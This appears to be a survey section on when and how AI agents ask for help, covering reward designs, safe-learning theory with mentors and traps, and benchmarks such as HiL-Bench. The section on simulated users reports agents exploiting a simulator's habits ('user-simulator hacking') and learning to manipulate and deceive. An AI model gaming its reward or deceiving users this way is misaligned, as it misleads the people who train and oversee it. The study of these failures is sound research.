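Nguyen and colleagues tested an agent that could ask for help in simulated buildings, where it had to find an object such as a mug in a kitchen. They trained its execution policy with detailed descriptions of its surroundings, then removed from those descriptions the room's name and all but the 100 most common types of object. The agent could recover these details by asking an assistant. It could also request a subgoal, and the assistant would choose a place about halfway to the current goal. Each request or movement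 carried a penalty of 0.01.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent reached the right place.

| What the agent requests | Known building, new starting room | Known building, new type of object | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| The goal description, once | 67.2 | 56.6 | 9.7 |
| The goal description once, and its location at every step | 97.8 | 81.7 | 9.4 |
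| As many requests as the learned policy, at mostly random times | 78.8 | 68.5 | 12.7 |
| Whatever the learned policy chooses | 85.8 | 78.2 | 19.8 |

In new buildings, the learned policy raised the success rate almost sevenfold, though it still failed in four out of five tasks. The timing of its requests helped, since making the same number at mostly random times succeeded in only 12.7 percent of tasks. The policy usually asked about the goal once, at the start, and requested subgoals in the middle of a task. In known buildings, asking for the location at every step worked better but took 12 requests per task instead of about 5.

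The main obstacle in new buildings was the execution policy. With a replacement that always reached its subgoals, the agent succeeded in 92.6 percent of tasks. Success also depended on the penalties for each request and movement. When both were 0.5, the agent learned to stop at once and failed every task.

The framework assumes that the assistant is always present and knows the agent's state, its goal and the best policy. Nguyen and colleagues departed from this in one test, where the assistant ignored the agent's request and answered one of the three possible requests at random. The agent's success rate in new buildings fell to 16.1 percent. But the assistant's information was still correct, so the test does not show how the agent would cope with a source that is absent or wrong.

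### Rewarding each question

A reward for the final result may give too little guidance. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch a particular object, such as one of several cups, after asking yes-or-no questions about its appearance, size or location. When they rewarded the robot only for completing parts of the task, it did little better than chance. They then gave a language model full information about the home, had it work out the best sequences of questions for each task, and used these to reward the robot at every step. The robot trained this way beat all the alternatives, by 40.3 percent in new homes and by 19.1 percent in tasks that required more questions than those in training.

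CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, needs only the correct final answer to score a question. If $y^*$ is that answer, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the agent's question, and $u$ is the user's reply, the score is

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability according to a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. Suppose a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks which year and the reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If it asks for "more context" and the user repeats the request, the score is close to 0.

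This score can't teach an agent that never asks, because it has no questions to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the request is ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and adds nothing for answering a clear request directly. If the agent thinks a request is ambiguous with probability $p$, this part of the reward favours asking when

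$$0.3p - 0.3(1-p) > -0.3p$$

which holds when $p$ is above one third. The table shows how the two additions affected a 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC. Answer quality is an F1 score from 0 to 1, based on how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Additions to the reward for a correct answer | Answer quality | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
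| Score for each question | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus for asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model rarely asked questions. The bonus affected when it asked more than the score did, and the score made its questions more useful. Without the bonus, the model also more often answered its own questions instead of waiting for the user.

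CIGAsk still asks many unnecessary questions. Only 16 percent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates about 60 percent of the cases in which it asks are clear. The figures come from a single training run per version. The bonus also requires someone to label each training example as ambiguous or clear.

Training worked much better when a frozen copy of the model scored the questions. When the model under training did the scoring, answer quality fell to 0.607 and the model asked for clarification on only 23 percent of ambiguous questions. The researchers attribute this to scores that shift as the model changes.

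### Making the question cost an input

CIGAsk's bonus builds one fixed trade-off into the model, but the right trade-off depends on the user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train a single model that adjusts to costs given in its prompt. The model can guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's or the women's team. The reward is

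$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta L$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions and $L$ is the number of words in the model's final answer. Suppose a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points. The model should prefer asking to guessing if $\alpha$ is 2, but not if it is 20. If covering both teams would also add 10 points but take 20 extra words, this is better than guessing when $\beta$ is 0.1, but not when it is 5.

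During training, one model plays a user who knows the intended meaning of a request, and another plays the assistant. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers find which sequence of actions, such as asking once and then answering, earns the highest average reward. They use the average because a guess can earn a high reward by luck. They then train the assistant on the best conversations that follow that sequence.

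Before training, the model asked more often as the cost of asking rose on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes many ambiguous ones. After training, it asked less often and adjusted sensibly to costs it had not seen before. Its average reward on ambiguous questions was 6.6, compared with 1.3 for always guessing and −34.5 for the untrained model with the same costs in its prompt. Accuracy rose much less, from 16.2 for the untrained model to 19.9, so most of the gain came from asking fewer questions and writing shorter answers. The model could ask at most one question, and someone still has to choose the costs.

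A related problem arises when an agent can ask for help only a limited number of times. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* that too much reward for asking makes an agent use up its requests early, while too little makes it avoid asking altogether. Finding the right reward by trial and error could mean training a new agent for each reward setting.

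They instead collect data once, with help arriving at random moments, and use it to calculate the right penalty $r$ for each request. If success is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the agent should ask when

$$r < \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta M}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much asking now raises the probability of eventual success, and $\Delta M$ is how many requests it adds on average, including later ones. If help raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and adds one request, the agent should ask when $r$ is below 0.2. The method adjusts $r$ until the expected number of requests fits the budget, then trains a model to make the resulting decisions. In simulated household tasks, agents that made about one request per task did roughly as well as agents that got help at every step, or about eight times per task. The help came from stronger models or extra computation rather than from people.

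Min and colleagues also tried having the agent ask for help whenever its estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. This was ineffective because help improved the situation only briefly. The agent then took over, got into trouble again and asked for more help.

### Training on software and database tasks

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to ask for missing information during longer tasks that involved repairing software or writing database queries. They trained it separately on 120 tasks of each kind and tested it on 30 others. Each question added 0.3 to the model's reward if it concerned a missing piece of information and subtracted 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, the reward also increased by the share of missing pieces the model had asked about.

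This reward encourages asking even when a question will probably be irrelevant. If four pieces are missing, a question about a new one earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding one is above about 15 percent. Trinh and colleagues also set the final reward to 0 when the model finds nothing, to discourage it from never asking. This makes no difference, because the share of missing pieces it found would be 0 anyway. A model that never asks still earns more than one that asks only irrelevant questions.

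The reward did not include success at the task, but the trained model asked more relevant questions, found more of the missing information and solved more tasks. The increase in solved tasks makes sense because the researchers had designed the tasks to require all the missing information.

Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, but less than training on the same kind of task did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve alone. However, with 30 test tasks, one extra success changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points. The same simulated person also answered in both domains. It gave the missing information when asked a specific question and called anything else irrelevant, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to question this particular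 source.

Questions during training can also reduce the need to ask later. In *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), an agent attempts each task eight times and looks for decisions where different choices led to different results. A stronger model, playing the role of an expert, sees the most important of these decisions and writes a short rule. After deployment, the agent retries a failed task with the rule if its attempt shows the mistake that the rule addresses. The agent's model does not change. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of benchmark and model, by 11.7 percentage points on average. Such a rule could record that a company always reports by fiscal quarter, but it could not specify what a manager means by an unusual request.

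### Questions that only look useful

A designer could reward an agent for questions that a language model judges to be good, but a question can look good without helping the agent. Deng and colleagues compared this reward with their own, which measures how much an exchange raises the probability of the user's true goal. Without clarification, their agent succeeded in 16.5 percent of retail tasks and 14.3 percent of airline tasks. Both rewards raised the retail figure to 18.3 percent. In airline tasks, which were not used in training, the judge's reward lowered success to 8.0 percent, while the other raised it to 17.3 percent. The model trained with the judge also asked more than twice as many questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference between the two rewards there is fewer than five successes per run.

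*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) sums separate rewards for task completion, proactivity and personalization. A sum like this keeps task success in the objective, but the designer must ensure that a high score on one reward cannot make up for failure on another.

### Questions fitted to a simulated user

Reinforcement learning needs so many conversations that a language model usually plays the user. An agent can then learn to exploit that model's habits, a problem that *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking". In its experiments, an agent whose simulated user gave less varied replies earned higher training rewards. But when a different model played the user, the agent's performance rose and then fell as training continued. More varied replies reduced the problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns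 that models trained on simulated users' feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive. As a check, it uses different language models as judges in training and testing.

Simulated users also tend to give fuller answers than real ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced about 40 percent of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with a note that they were inaudible. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with complete replies then succeeded in 41.2 percent of retail tasks, down from 53.9 percent, and 74.6 percent of booking tasks, down from 85.5 percent. Training with incomplete replies did not reliably help. A prompt that warned the agent about missing information made it ask five times as often after an incomplete reply, but changed its success rate by less than 2 points. The agent had trouble recognising what it lacked, and listed as missing about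 half of the details it had already received.

Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how training assigns credit. In their method, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried before each action. Ordinary training gives every step in an attempt the same credit, but this method also compares steps that different attempts took in the same situation and gives more credit to those that led to better results. For example, suppose two attempts at a booking both lack the date, and one agent asks for it while the other repeats a failed search. If asking leads to a better result, that step gets more credit than the repeated search.

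With incomplete replies, this raised the success rate on booking tasks from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for a smaller one. Training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so the smaller model's gain could be due to chance.

Few of these experiments involve real people. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a study of robots that fetch objects, is an exception. It tests the same trained agent on 50 tasks with a simulated user and with a real one. The person's replies averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user, but the agent succeeded almost as often with the person, in 27 tasks instead of 29. It did worse with the person mainly when a short reply did not distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby.

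## How many questions safe learning requires

These training methods let an agent fail in thousands of simulated tasks, each of which starts afresh. After deployment, some mistakes are permanent, such as a report-writing agent deleting the only copy of last year's accounts. An agent that is still learning after deployment has to avoid such mistakes, and several theorists have studied how many questions it must ask to do so.

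Small error rates compound quickly. A policy that is 99.9 percent safe at every step has only a $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ probability of completing 1,000 steps without a disaster. Over 5,000 steps, the probability is below 0.01.

Most guarantees in learning theory concern the average regret per step, which has to approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. Regret here compares the agent with a reference policy in the true world, not under the worst possible reward function. Such a guarantee is too weak when mistakes can be permanent. Suppose an agent's risk of causing a disaster is $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step, which is 10 percent in a run of 100 steps and 1 percent in a run of 10,000. The sum of these risks over all steps still rises from 10 to 100, so the agent is almost certain to cause a disaster over 10,000 steps. The agent is safe only if this sum approaches zero.

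### Traps

Kosoy defines a trap as a state where, once the agent enters it, regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, whatever the agent does. In Kosoy's example, an agent can take action $a$ or action $b$. In one possible world, $a$ always earns a reward of 1, while $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped.

The agent's first action determines its score, but it has no evidence about which action to choose. If it chooses at random, it loses about 500 of a possible 1,000 points on average over 1,000 steps. Trial and error cannot help, because the agent can identify the trap only by entering it.

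Standard guarantees avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting state after each episode, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A third kind measures the agent only against what it could still achieve from its present state, so an agent stuck in a trap incurs no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. The accuracy guarantees for agents that accept a penalty to see their rewards have a similar gap, since they limit the number of bad steps but not the harm one bad step can do.

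### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can act for itself or delegate the step to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The advisor never enters a trap.
- In every state, the advisor has a probability greater than some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.
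- The true world is one of $N$ possible MDPs that the agent already knows about, each with finitely many states and actions. Each possibility also specifies how the advisor behaves.

Under these assumptions, one question is enough in the two-world example. The advisor takes $a$ in the first world and $b$ in the second, so the agent can tell from the choice which world it is in.

In general, the agent works in blocks of steps. At the start of each block, it uses Thompson sampling to pick a possible world and follows an optimal policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other worlds it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action in one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards any world whose probability falls below a threshold. This reduces the number of questions but carries a small risk of discarding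 the true world.

The bounds depend on the discount factor $\gamma$ through the effective length of the run, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Total regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of this length, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the 1/4 power. Without the other factors, the bounds for an effective length of 10,000 steps would be a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations.

Those other factors are large, however. Both bounds also grow as $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for 100 possible worlds. Even counting only that factor, the regret bound is below the largest possible loss only if the run lasts more than about a trillion steps. Kosoy's theorem shows that a slowly growing number of questions can be enough, but it does not give a useful estimate for a real system.

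The agent can also become much better than its advisor, because Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy. An advisor who picks the best action only one time in a hundred is good enough in principle, provided the other 99 choices are safe.

### A mentor and a product of probabilities

An agent in the real world rarely has a complete list of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list with an assumption about similar situations. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows the agent the action $\pi^m(x_t)$.

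The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run, so the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The agent never sees the payoffs. In practice, people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

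To use the mentor's answers elsewhere, the agent relies on *local generalization*. This assumption says that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The left side is the change in safety if the agent faces input $x$ but uses the mentor's action for $x'$. The right side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. If $L$ is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, using the action for $x'$ adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

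### When asking less and less leads to disaster

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent's rate of asking falls to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Its risk is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

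For example, suppose $L$ is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a run of a million steps divided into 10,000 sections. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It chooses wrongly in about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe is roughly $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000.

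The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrongly would avoid catastrophe with a probability of about 0.6 or more.

### When the agent can stop asking so often

The same paper also proves that both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn. For example, if the mentor shuts down a machine whenever its temperature exceeds a fixed limit, every answer narrows the range in which the limit can lie, which also helps the agent at temperatures it has never asked about. In the proof of the negative result, by contrast, the mentor could follow any pattern across the sections.

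Plaut and colleagues define "learnable" using two standard measures of how complicated a class of policies is. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for the temperature policies, because no policy in the class shuts the machine down at 60 degrees and keeps it running at 80. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition.

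The agent's algorithm has two parts:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and chooses one at random according to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random steps and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Before following the chosen policy, it looks for a similar input for which the mentor took the same action. If there is none close enough, it asks.

The first part limits how many times the agent acts differently from the mentor. The second limits the harm each time it does, because local generalization applies to the similar input. Multiplying the two limits gives the bound on regret. As runs get longer, the number of mistakes can grow, but the harm from each one shrinks faster.

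The limits depend on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The table gives their values for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

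With one dimension, the agent asks a question at a tenth of its steps and adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. With ten dimensions, it asks at almost three quarters of its steps, and the bound allows an added risk of 52 percentage points. These are upper limits, so a better algorithm might need far fewer questions.

In the learnable case, the agent asks at a smaller and smaller share of its steps as runs get longer, though the bound on the total number of questions still grows without limit, as $T^{5/6}$ with one dimension. The negative result is often misread to mean that a safe agent must always keep asking at a constant rate. Plaut and colleagues write that an algorithm "either constantly queries the mentor or is nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe", but this applies to the general case, where the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

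### Actions with lasting consequences

In this model, an agent succeeds if it avoids catastrophe, even if it achieves nothing else. The model also compares the agent's performance with the mentor's on the same inputs, although a different action might have led to a different situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which some moves are irreversible, the agent has to earn reward, and nobody resets it. The paper allows infinitely many states, while Kosoy's method needs a finite number.

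They compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes everything it loses from then on.

The proof turns an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one in three stages. The first stage takes an algorithm that is given the correct action at every step and adapts it to learn from a random sample of steps. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Catastrophe here means ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. If the total risk of catastrophe is at most $R$ and each step's reward is at most 1, the expected loss of reward relative to the mentor over $T$ steps is at most about $R \times T$.

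The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again omitting other factors. Both are *sublinear*, meaning they grow more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step approaches zero. An agent that meets the regret bound therefore cannot have a fixed probability of falling into a costly trap early on, because its expected regret would then grow in proportion to $T$.

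The guarantee is still weak for runs of realistic length. With one dimension and a million steps, the regret bound is about 32,000. If falling into a trap early would lose nearly all of the million points, the bound allows about a 3 percent chance of such a fall. Reducing this chance to 0.3 percent requires a run 10,000 times as long.

Sublinear regret also does little to limit when harm happens or how serious it is outside the reward function. An agent that destroys a machine in the last 1,000 steps of a million loses at most 1,000 points. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues separately guarantees that the total added risk of catastrophe, including late disasters, approaches zero. This guarantee applies to any harm whose probability satisfies local generalization, whether or not the reward function includes it.

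### Fewer questions for well-behaved inputs

An agent can need far fewer questions when its inputs are random and its task has a simple structure. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must match each user's question to the right prepared answer. The system can either guess, without ever learning whether it was right, or pay an expert for the correct label.

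One cautious algorithm represents each user's question as a point in space and assumes that the points for each label form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. If the expert has given several points the same label, every point between them must have that label too. The algorithm labels such points itself and asks the expert about all others, so it never makes a mistake.

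In one dimension, the expected number of expert calls is at most $2N\log(T+1)$ for $N$ labels. With two labels and a million questions from users, that is about 55 calls. No algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than $\log T$ in this setting. In $d$ dimensions, the upper bound on regret grows as $(\log T)^d$.

The number of questions stays low because the points are independent random draws. An adversary could keep choosing points near the boundary between two labels, where the system can't yet tell which label is correct. The system would have to pay the expert almost every time or accept a constant chance of error, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$.

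High dimensions are a problem here too, because the number of expert labels needed for the known regions to cover much of the space is exponential in $d$, and language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a setting that lets the system guess when a point is much closer to one known region than to the others. In tests with questions from the website Quora, this version had lower regret than three alternatives, and it did best when it guessed quite freely. But it is no longer guaranteed never to be wrong, so it suits customer support better than decisions with permanent effects.

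### Is the mentor good enough?

All the mentor guarantees compare the agent's performance with the mentor's, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly can cause one too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The unreliable helpers described earlier, who tire, guess or repeat the same mistake, do not meet this standard.

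Other researchers allow experts to change, but only where mistakes are recoverable. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study a classifier whose experts come and go and vary in reliability. Under their assumptions, its regret grows at most as $T^{2/3}$. To learn which experts are reliable, the classifier sometimes chooses at random among all the available labels and experts, and in an environment with traps, one such choice could be a mistake it can't recover from.

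The agent may also need to learn how to use flawed answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the regret of an agent that learns to correct experts' answers while deciding which answers to request. The bound includes the errors the agent makes before its corrections are accurate, so the method is acceptable only if those errors are tolerable.

### Can the agent recognise what is new?

Plaut and colleagues' agent has to know which past situations resemble the present one. An agent tidying a shared drive might find two folders with almost identical names and contents, one a spare copy and the other the company's only backup. If it judges similarity by names and contents, it might delete the backup without asking. Local generalization holds only if the similarity measure reflects the differences that matter for safety. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the algorithm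 needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

The agent also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. The proof doesn't apply if the class excludes the mentor's policy. A broader class is more likely to include it but raises the bounds on both regret and the number of questions.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) avoids both requirements with an agent that is pessimistic about anything new. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as $-B$ is possible, where $B$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from an unfamiliar plan. Whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it would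 not have tried.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, while the share of time it spends under a mentor's control shrinks toward zero. If $B$ is large enough, the agent's own policy will also never be the first to cause any event that a short enough computer program can recognise, so if the mentors never cause such an event, neither will the agent.

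The required $B$ doubles with each extra bit in the length of that program, and the bound on safety handovers grows in proportion to $B$. If $B$ is 1,000, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent initially gives the true world a probability of $2^{-100}$, the bound is about 6.9 million handovers. The agent also avoids harmless new actions, so it may never discover a good strategy that its mentors would not try.

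No computer can run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable world. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines when a learned approximation would still hand over control at the right times. An error in the predicted probabilities can change the estimated value by up to $B+1$ times the size of the error. If $B$ is 1,000, an error of 0.001 could change the value by about 1, so the approximation is sure to make the right decision only if the value is more than about 1 away from the threshold.

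### Partial and delayed answers

The mentor models assume that the agent sees the complete current state. Learning can become much harder if the agent has to ask about hidden parts of the state and can see only some of them at a time. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, prove that in the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with episode length. With three actions and 20 steps per episode, the number is proportional to $3^{19}$, or about 1.2 billion. Asking about different parts at different steps does not help in their example, because the agent can never tell from the answers whether it is on the right path. Learning is feasible in two special cases. In one, the agent also gets noisy information about the parts it didn't ask about. In the other, the parts change independently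 and there are limits on how the agent adapts its questions.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can send its answers to experts for review, though the answers may wait in a queue. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. As in the Bayes risk rule, it requests a review when the expected loss from an error exceeds the penalty for asking, but here that penalty includes the extra delay for later questions.

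The system doesn't know at first how often the model is right, so it uses a deliberately low estimate. If the estimate were too high, the system would skip the reviews it needs to correct it. If the model's accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the point where a review becomes worthwhile, regret grows only as $\log T$. In the worst case, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

These results show that an agent can learn from delayed answers, but not that it can do so safely. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer, however doubtful. This is tolerable if an error does little harm, but not if it destroys the only backup.

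An agent that can safely do nothing can abstain instead of asking. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent acts only on inputs fairly close to those it knows, and stops acting in regions where results show acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

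Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Caution also works only if abstaining is safe. An agent tidying a shared drive can leave alone any folder it is unsure about until the manager replies, but a self-driving car in moving traffic may have no safe way to wait.

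## Testing whether an agent asks well

Unlike the agents in these proofs, a language model that decides for itself when to ask does not follow a known algorithm, so its designers have to test it. Most agent benchmarks are of little use for this because they give complete instructions and score only the result. Even if the instructions leave something out, an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks.

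### Removing information from a solvable task

Researchers can test asking with this procedure:

1. Choose a task that the agent can solve with complete instructions.
2. Remove a piece of information, or make it vague or contradictory.
3. Run the agent without letting it ask, and check that it now fails.
4. Restore the information, and check that the agent succeeds.
5. Give the agent the incomplete task and a tool for asking a source that knows what is missing.
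6. Score both the questions and the results.

For example, a tester could change "fiscal quarter" to "quarter" in a request for a quarterly report. If the agent builds the right report without asking, perhaps because it finds last year's report in the shared folder, it didn't need to ask. If it fails even with the original wording, it has trouble building the report rather than knowing when to ask.

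*LHAW*, published in February 2026, automates much of this procedure. A language model splits a task's instructions into pieces and rates each one from 0 to 1 on how much the task depends on it and how easily an agent could guess it. It gives priority to pieces with a high value of

$$\text{importance} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The researchers remove one or two pieces from a task, then run agents on the new version several times. The version is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed and others fail, and "benign" if every run succeeds. They discard versions that have become a different but valid task. For instance, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which gives an agent no reason to ask anything.

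The final collection has 285 versions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. The benign versions show whether an agent asks when it could have worked out the answer itself.

### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench, the April 2026 benchmark on which Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask, contains 300 tasks, half on repairing software and half on writing database queries. The tasks have 1,131 gaps (pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory), an average of almost four per task.

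Most gaps appear only once the agent starts work. A request for a list of "overcrowded" schools looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds no definition of overcrowding. The agent has to start the task, notice the gap, confirm that the files don't fill it, and then ask. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if agents solved it less than 5 percent of the time without asking and at least one model solved it at least 85 percent of the time when given all the missing information.

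They score the questions with a measure called *Ask-F1*. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall $R$ is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. An agent therefore can't get a good score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and finds four of the gaps. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is about 14.5 percent.

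The benchmark also measures how often an agent solves a task in at least one of three runs. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks and 69.1 percent of the software tasks. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3 percent of the database tasks and 9.4 percent of the software tasks.

This drop is large partly because an agent usually has to fill every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in database tasks. If it had asked about each of four gaps independently with that probability, it would have asked about all four in $0.61^4$, or about 14 percent, of runs. With three runs per task, it would have asked about all four in at least one run for 36 percent of tasks, which is close to its actual success rate.

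Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first on the leaderboard kept by Trinh and colleagues, with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. The margins of error are more than 4 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The scores appear to be success rates for both kinds of task combined.

Some of the improvement may come from changes in how the test is run, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 24 when the benchmark came out and now scores 38.3 on this leaderboard. Even so, the best new scores are about twice its current score and fall within the 75 to 91 percent range that the original models reached with complete information, so the early conclusion that no model could judge when to ask is out of date. However, a success rate doesn't show how many questions the new models needed. They may also be better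 at guessing, which testers could check by running them again without the tool for asking.

### The software around the model

How often a model asks also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial and open-source harnesses. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3 percent. Both had a built-in tool for asking but seldom used it. In some harnesses, the default instructions discouraged or prevented questions once the agent started implementing its plan.

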